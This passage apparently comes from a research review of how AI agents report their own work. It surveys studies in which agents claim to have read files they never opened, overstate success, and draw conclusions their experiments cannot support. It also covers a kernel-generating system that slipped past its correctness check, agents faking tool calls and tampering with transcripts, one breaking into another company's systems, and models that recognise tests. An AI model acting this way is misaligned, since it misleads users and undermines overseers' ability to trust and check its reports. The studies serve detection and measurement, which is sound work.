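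Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators work from raw logs and statistics. They acknowledge that they observed these failures in only four projects and didn't measure how often each occurred. They also didn't test their remedies in controlled experiments.

### Honest data and a conclusion too far

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model and found a subtler problem. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Because the papers weren't online, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to graphics processors for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

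The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that the team fixed. They debugged machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. Both were clear rejections, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design a way to detect this using the model's internal workings. The agent tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued in its paper that internal signals offer no advantage over methods that use only the model's predictions.

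Viet Nguyen, who led the original research, called this "a huge leap". The failure of a few signals doesn't show that every possible signal would fail. He didn't dispute the individual results, and wrote that in his experience those signals don't work either. The agent's paper also recommended an alarm that uses only predictions. The alarm beat two earlier methods on artificially altered data, but on real changes in data its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the paper didn't compare it with the earlier methods there. Nguyen also thought the alarm largely repeated published work.

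The other paper was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality through changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent claimed that traits such as cheerfulness correspond to distinct, repeatable directions of change. David Africa, one of the original researchers, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, and that the results didn't extend to a set of ten. He also questioned how the agent measured the traits. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, which could make its control look better than it was. Even by the paper's own account, the approach was no better than an existing one in a fair comparison.

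Neither agent had invented its results. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a more attractive conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. When one replication seemed to reverse the negative finding about internal signals, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Nguyen called the paper's reasoning unscientific, but in the same review praised its honesty and thorough list of limitations.

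These papers therefore show agents drawing conclusions that their results couldn't support, rather than reporting results they did not get. Comparing the paper with the logs would not reveal this problem. Someone has to judge whether the experiments were adequate, and here that took experts who had spent months on the same question.

The agents had already received much of this criticism. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper had objected that six failed statistics don't show there is no advantage, which is essentially Nguyen's point. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and they cited its verdict in their final reports.

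In five instances, subagents (helpers that the main agent delegates work to) made up or misrepresented results. The main agent had been told to double-check their work, and it caught all five. The evaluators in Trehan and Chopra's projects relied on report files instead, but the models and setups differed too much to attribute the better result here to double-checking alone.

The evidence covers two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. One of the other runs repeated the work on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reported a negative result rather than inventing a positive one. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews so that others could judge them.

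### What happens to the next reader

An overstated write-up does more damage when other agents use it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt writes that in his experience, an agent that takes a shortcut on a hard task often doesn't make this clear in its write-up. The next agent on the project accepts the write-up and builds on the faulty work without warning the user.

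A separate reviewer helps, but Greenblatt has seen reviewers come away from a write-up believing that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. When a reviewer found a gap, the agent might call it a documented limitation or leave it for future work, and reviewers often accepted the excuse.

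Overstated reports can also distort the choice between several attempts. Suppose one agent completes 70% of a project and lists what is missing, while another completes 40% and presents the work as finished. A reviewer that relies on the write-ups may prefer the second, and a user who picks the best-reviewed attempt would then keep the worse one. Greenblatt reports that reviewers' ratings are sometimes poorly correlated with actual progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheats and overstates its work look better but accomplish less.

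His account rests mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gives no failure rates, and says that he gives agents unusually hard tasks with little supervision, which probably makes these problems more common. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' main runs behaved differently. The agents' own reviewer didn't accept a draft in any round of revision, although it saw only the paper. This may be because those papers disclosed their weaknesses, which gave the reviewer grounds for rejection that an overstated paper would have hidden. But Kirgis and colleagues note that the reviewer may simply have rejected everything, which these runs can't rule out because both papers deserved rejection.

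People and ordinary software can fail in the same role. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. In the company's report, Robert Tjarko Lange and colleagues called the accompanying archive of kernels "verified".

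Outsiders then failed to reproduce the speed-ups. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to marking one's own homework. The system produced kernels that scored well and the company published the scores, so the speed-ups could be reported without the system writing a false sentence.

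Sakana AI's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed the old checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and proposes a stricter benchmark. But the archive of about 30,000 kernels remained in use. A year after the archive's release, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to screen the archived kernels before comparing its own with them. For each of 59 problems, it started with the fastest kernel listed as correct and moved to the next fastest if that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch.

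### Results with outside support

Some agents' results are supported by more than the agent's own account. The one successful attempt in ResearchGym's main runs was on a task about explaining a model's predictions from data that change over time. On the original paper's evaluation script, the agent scored 0.589 on one measure, compared with 0.463 for the paper's own method. On a second measure it scored 0.525, below even the baseline's 0.573. Averaging the ratios of the agent's scores to the paper's puts the agent about 7% ahead. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agent had kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors. But its performance was inconsistent, and over its three attempts at the task it averaged 0.329 on the first measure, compared with the baseline's 0.448.

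Developers report more successes on tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of the field includes a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline at making a small language model train faster. As with the CUDA kernels, this claim depends on the scoring program being sound.

Peer review is the usual outside check on papers. Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by another of its systems, The AI Scientist-v2, to a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Intology reported that a major language technology conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

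Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that a paper's result is right. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. Trehan and Chopra's paper on jailbreak detection also passed an audit of its code by the conference organisers.

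## Coding agents that report work they did not do

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, found that OpenAI's model claimed actions it could not have taken, such as running code when it had no tool to do so. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and trained later models to admit failure.

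A user who knew which tools o3 had could tell that such a claim was false. Today's coding agents can run code, open files and query databases, so a claim like "I ran the tests" is often true. Someone has to read the transcript to check whether it is.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to automate this comparison. Its five tasks are long but feasible, whereas some earlier tests made tasks impossible, for example with broken tools or missing files, to see whether the agent admitted it. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the fourth, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. In the fifth, it turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan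 for the team's next round of work.

Each task's files fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model. The proofs, the largest set, would fill 76% of the smallest window. The requests were neutral and included an instruction to report how the agent had scoped its review.

A file counts as touched if a tool shows the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. The agent may get that line by opening the file, searching it or printing many files at once, and lines read by its subagents count too. Seeing a file's name is not enough. This rule is lenient, because one line is enough however long the file is.

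Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the runs (67.9%). In 409 of these incomplete runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 (27.5%) it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a combined rate of 80.4%. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 152.

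| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
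| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

The ranking of the models depends on whether omissions count as misleading. Grok 4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims, but it usually did not mention the work it had left undone, so its share of misleading reports is close to that of Claude Fable 5. The software around the proprietary models also differed, which may explain some of the variation.

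Claude Sonnet 5 made the clearest false claim. In the proof task, it opened one of 240 files but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In the release task, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files but wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". It missed a planted defect in one of the 46 files it never opened.

Omissions can be harder to spot, because each statement may be true. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and Terra had seen the contents of only 136. A reader could easily conclude from this sentence that it had reviewed them all. By contrast, in one proof review Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called a group of 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

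Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs into admissions, omissions and explicit claims. Its input was the agent's final message, any saved report and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed complete coverage or had failed to mention the gap. Those disagreements don't affect the 80.4% figure. However, repeated judging cannot detect a consistent bias, because a biased judge would make the same error all eight times.

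The benchmark probably undercounts false claims, because it counts a claim to have read every file as supported if the agent saw any part of each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the benchmark treats that claim as supported. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task to see what users lose when a review is incomplete. The infrastructure files, for example, contained a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. Before testing any agents, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect and stopped reporting it once they had repaired it.

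| Type of report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest, while a user who believes a false claim of completeness has no reason to look again.

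Most misses happened because the agents had not read all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all of those lines and 1.8% of the others. The false claims did not themselves cause the misses.

Agents sometimes approved a file after reading the defect in it. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. A transcript check would not catch this kind of false report, because the agent did open the file.

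### Delegating the reading

If agents skip files because reading them all is tedious, dividing the work among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. They told each model either to delegate substantial parts of the review or to do everything itself, and ran 600 reviews under each instruction.

| Measure | No subagents | Subagents required |
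|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Explicit false claims, share of incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the reviews and left far fewer incomplete, which reduced the total number of misleading reports from 276 to 183. But the agents were less open about incomplete reviews. They made explicit false claims less often but failed to mention the gap much more often. A user would therefore be better off with delegation overall, but should trust a claim of completeness no more than before.

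The 93.8% also comes from a different set of runs. Claude Opus 5 left only six reviews incomplete when it delegated, compared with 28 when it worked alone, and those six may have been unusual in other ways. Within each of the two model families, stronger models that skipped files were about as likely to mislead the user as weaker models that did.

### How far the benchmark generalises

The rates apply to demanding reviews. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims, so Smyth and colleagues made the sets larger and spread the evidence for each defect across connected files. Real codebases have these properties too, but many everyday requests involve only one or two files, which give an agent little reason to skip anything.

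They also refined the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading share of the twelve models, and its share might have been even lower if the tasks had been developed against another company's model. Twenty repetitions measure how much a model varies on one task, but they don't make up for having only five tasks. The files are not public because future models could learn the planted defects from them, so researchers will need approval to repeat the exact test.

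### Complaints in real coding sessions

Logs of ordinary work can show whether agents also misreport outside benchmarks. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

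In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600, the agent misreported the status of its own work. In one, a developer asked an agent to check again, item by item, that a task was complete and that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was functionally complete. When the developer tried the feature, it failed with a database error because a required column did not exist.

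Agents rarely corrected themselves. Only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes had a resolution recorded in the log, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. These figures cover every kind of problem, not just false reports.

From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of messages developers sent, while false reports made up a growing share of those episodes. That share can grow without false reports becoming more common. Suppose developers object 40 times, and ten of those objections, or 25%, are to false reports. If objections to other faults then fall from 30 to 15, the same ten make up 40% of the total.

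Part of the growth may be due to developers switching to command-line agents. False reports appeared in 26.66% of episodes from these agents, compared with 20.36% from agents in code editors, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analyzed each group separately, the share of false reports rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The evidence for a shift towards false reporting is therefore weaker than the overall trend suggests. Still, agents seem to have improved less at reporting than at writing code, since faulty code made up a shrinking share of the episodes.

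In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for problems with delegated tasks and found 6,623. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had reported actions it never took. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed it.

People post about failures they notice and remember, so Reddit posts can't show how common a failure is. Mittal and colleagues tested this in a survey of 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure, only about half described a specific one. Participants then read short scenarios covering all 23 kinds of failure in the study, and at least one person recognised each kind from experience. Participants also rated the more severe kinds as harder to notice. If that holds for false reports, studies that depend on complaints will tend to miss the most damaging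 reports.

### Kinds of unfaithful claim

Some complaints in Tang and colleagues' data are detailed enough to show what the agent got wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started from 1,221 annotations in the part of that data called SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims into four categories and eleven subtypes, and a claim can belong to more than one.

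| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Incomplete work presented as complete (110), conditions the code does not handle (71), an intermediate result taken as proof that a feature works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong results of checks (21), wrong account of actions (13), wrong quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Causes the agent had not established (25), wrong rules about how a tool behaves (17) |
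| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Work credited to the wrong object (13), to the wrong version (12) or information to the wrong source (3) |

Few of these reports are entirely made up. In one case of overstated success, a user asked an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". The tests and the push were real, but neither showed that the pull request had changed. The agent had pushed to the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a contributor's copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent first tried another push, which changed nothing, then found the right repository and delivered the work.

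In the other categories, agents also tend to do real work but draw a wrong conclusion from it. One agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a one-line summary. The summary gave the number of files and a note that the tool had made no fixes, which shows only that the check ran. A later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health result it relied on was for the previous version because the new one had not started yet.

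Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if it contradicts the agent's records or goes further than they support. By this definition, an agent that blames a particular component for a fault without isolating the cause makes an unfaithful claim, even if its guess turns out to be right. Smyth and colleagues' definition of an overclaim is narrower because it requires a contradiction.

The table includes only cases in which a user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it. Users notice a feature that visibly fails more easily than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those in the table.

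### What the claims cost users

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the first misleading report to the last activity that dealt with it. On average, users sent 4.3 further messages and agents worked for 12.7 minutes. A few long cases raise these averages. The median case took three messages and 5.6 minutes, while one in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times include only the minutes when the agent was responding or using tools, not the time a user spent testing the feature or writing the complaint.

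Users were also more dissatisfied. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled 40.3% of their messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that first raised the problem, the figure was still 30.7%. Some of this dissatisfaction probably came from the broken software rather than the false report about it, and the comparison can't separate the two.

### How often reports contain such claims

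The cases above all began with a complaint. To find out how common unfaithful claims are, whether or not anyone objects, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions from SWE-chat and took one report from each where they could. After removing reports outside the study's scope, they had 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the transcript up to that point, and another checked the result.

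The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The true number could be higher, because the records were not enough to settle some claims and the reports containing them stayed in the total. The sessions come from developers who work in public repositories and agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies may be higher or lower.

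### Checking claims against the transcript

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It receives the agent's complete report and the transcript up to the point where the agent wrote that report. It doesn't receive later messages, in which a user might complain or the agent might admit the error. It first picks out the claims that the records could confirm or refute, then looks for evidence on each one, guided by the categories above. For a claim of completion, it checks what the task required and which conditions the agent tested. For a deployment claim, it checks whether the evidence belongs to the right version. It returns a verdict on each claim, with the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

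The baseline was the same model, given the same records and a one-sentence request to find any unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues compared both with the human annotations of 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Same model, one-sentence request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

A baseline that simply asked a strong model to check each report missed four in ten unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector missed about one in eight and raised fewer false alarms. In one case, an agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the saved code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, while the baseline found no clear problem.

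FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. The transcript showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate the detector's scores. The test doesn't show whether the taxonomy caused the improvement, because FaithDetector also differs from the baseline in its instructions and output format.

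Any method of this kind depends on an accurate transcript. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Smyth and colleagues report that, according to the evaluation organisation METR, some of these agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Software outside the agent's control therefore has to record the transcript.

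### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The studies in this section give rates from about 10% to 80%, but each rate is a share of something different.

| Study | Rate | Share of what | How the study identified a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Benchmark reviews in which the agent skipped a file | Automatic count of touched files, then a model's reading of the report |
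| Smyth and colleagues | 52.8% | The same reviews, explicit false claims only | As above |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% | Sampled work reports | Researchers' comparison of claims with the transcript |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% | Episodes in which a developer objected | The developer's objection, as a model interpreted it |
| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% | Failures that users described on Reddit | The user's own account |

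The 80.4% excludes reviews in which the agent touched all the files. Across all 1,140 runs, 54.6% of reports were misleading and 35.9% contained explicit false claims. The 35.9% is close to the 37.2% for real work reports only by coincidence, since it counts a single kind of false claim in five difficult tasks, while the 37.2% counts any unsupported claim in everyday work.

The 22.6% leaves out every false report that no developer objected to. It also depends on how many other mistakes agents make, so an agent whose only mistake was one false report would score 100%.

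Even within one data set, the rate of unfaithful reporting depends on whether it is measured per claim or per report. The precision and recall figures imply that about one in five settled claims in FaithDetector's test was unfaithful, compared with more than one in three of the sampled reports. The rate per report is higher because reports contained nearly six settled claims on average, so each had several chances to include an unfaithful one. A developer deciding whether to trust an entire report needs the rate per report, while the rate per claim is more useful for judging a particular sentence.

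The studies also overlap. Yang and colleagues based their taxonomy on complaints that Tang and colleagues had identified, and drew their random sample from one of the collections of sessions that Tang and colleagues used. Their findings therefore don't independently confirm that false reports are common. OverclaimBench provides separate evidence, since its tasks and runs are unrelated to those sessions.

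### What developers measure themselves

AI companies describe a model's abilities and risks in a document called a system card, and several recent ones cover false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 on "false completion claims" in their system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. This matters more as users delegate more, because the main agent can describe its own actions accurately and still give a false report. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

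Companies can examine far more usage than outside researchers can, but they also choose the tests and decide what to publish. A good score on a company's own test may not carry over to other tasks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised its section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI clarified which tests it created after training the model, and stated that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The results also call for caution because some failures remain, monitoring has limits, and there is evidence that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

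The same revision expands the discussion of models that reason about how a grader will score or reward them. An agent that does this could report its work more accurately in tests than elsewhere. Monitoring models at work is a partial remedy. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it now monitors complete transcripts of internal use, including the model's written reasoning, and that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

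In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The reported reason was that the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been authorised to work in. An agent can exceed its permissions and still describe accurately what it did, so the decision is weak evidence of how accurate the model's work reports were.

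## How well models predict and judge their own success

A user who can't rely on an agent's work report can instead ask the agent how likely the work is to have succeeded. If these estimates were accurate, the user could accept the patches (proposed code changes) rated likely to succeed and check the others. An estimate before the work would also help, because an agent that expected to fail could hand the task to a person straight away.

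### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. For each task, one agent did the work and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The tasks require an average of 107 lines of changes across four files, and a patch counts as working if it passes hidden tests.

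Before the work began, the estimating agent had the task description and could read the project's files but not run or change anything. During the work, it gave estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the working agent's steps, based on the record so far. Afterwards, it received the finished patch and could inspect the changed project, but still couldn't run the tests. In a variant of this last stage, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

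| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is well above the actual rate. Gemini's average of 99% leaves almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. In the ordinary review after the work, the agents rated 72% of the failed patches at least 70% likely to succeed. A team that automatically accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would accept most of the failed ones.

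After finishing the work, the agents estimated their own success less accurately than if they had always stated their model's average success rate. Their estimates had Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Always stating the average would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

### Why seeing the patch may not help

For all three models, agents that had read the finished patch were slightly worse at separating successes from failures than agents that had read only the task, even though they had more information. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini.

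Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the patch acts as an anchor. Before there is a patch, the agent has to think about what makes the task difficult. Once it has one, it tends to check whether the code looks reasonable, and a capable model's wrong patches usually do. One failed patch was meant to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was finding the exact name of a setting in Chromium (the software underneath the browser) without a reference. The agent that saw the patch was satisfied with its logic and estimated 82%.

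Using the same model to do the work and review it may have made the overconfidence worse. A model that hasn't learned the correct name of a setting is likely to produce a plausible wrong one, and a reviewing agent that runs on the same model lacks the information to spot the error. Favouritism towards a model's own work is a poor explanation for the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 cases, the judges were overconfident in every combination, but only GPT rated its own patches higher than the other model's. GPT rated its own at 74% on average and Gemini's at 51%, while Gemini rated its own at 72% and GPT's at 91%.

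None of the differences between the estimates before and after the work is statistically significant. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the confidence intervals are wide. GPT's 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap almost as much. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models moved in the same direction, but three independent results would do so a quarter of the time even if seeing the patch made no difference. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch brought no visible improvement, and even that is a problem for anyone who uses an agent to review finished work.

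### Doubt during the work

The estimates fell as the work went on.

| Model | At 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, and average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". If the models had been gradually recognising their failures, confidence should have fallen mostly in the runs that went on to fail. A rule that stopped every run with falling confidence would have been about as likely to discard a successful run as a failed one.

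Claude's drop in confidence was weakly related to the outcome, but in the wrong direction. Its estimates fell by 46 points in successful runs and by 38 in failed ones. Gemini's estimates became better at separating successful runs from failed ones, with AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the next two, but the size of its drop in confidence had no significant relationship with success.

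At the 75% mark, GPT was overconfident by only 12 points, its smallest gap at any stage, but its AUROC was still 0.53. Its average estimate had moved closer to its actual success rate, while its ability to distinguish successes from failures had hardly improved, possibly because nearly every long coding run contains errors and false starts, including the runs that end well. The prompt also asked the estimating agent to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt about any run that wasn't smooth.

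Claude's average rose from 17% three quarters of the way through the work to 61% for the finished patch. The agent that judged the patch didn't have the record of that work. The jump fits the idea that a clean final product hides the difficulties of making it, although the two stages also used different prompts.

### Asking for bugs

Among the single estimates made after the work, the variant that searched for bugs was the best calibrated. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%.

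A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how the instruction to look for bugs can help. The patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw that the new line matched the lines around it and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response anyway, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

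The extra search roughly doubled the steps and cost per patch, from 12.7 steps and $0.23 to 23.4 steps and $0.52. The user gets better judgment for that money if the estimates fall more on failed patches than on working ones, but only lower numbers if they fall equally on both. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction seems to have lowered its confidence regardless of whether the patch worked. Claude's fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so those two models do seem to have found some real faults. Claude's AUROC also rose from 0.55 to 0.64. But neither model's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

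Asking several models is no substitute for looking for bugs. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs after the work, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were right. So agreement between models is weak evidence when they all tend to predict success.

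### Rescaling the estimates

A cheaper correction leaves the agent alone and adjusts its numbers. Platt scaling takes past estimates with known outcomes and fits an S-shaped curve to them:

adjusted estimate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × original estimate + b))

Fitting sets a and b so that the adjusted estimates match the outcomes as closely as possible. When Kaddour and colleagues applied this to the ordinary estimates GPT made after the work, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from the search for bugs.

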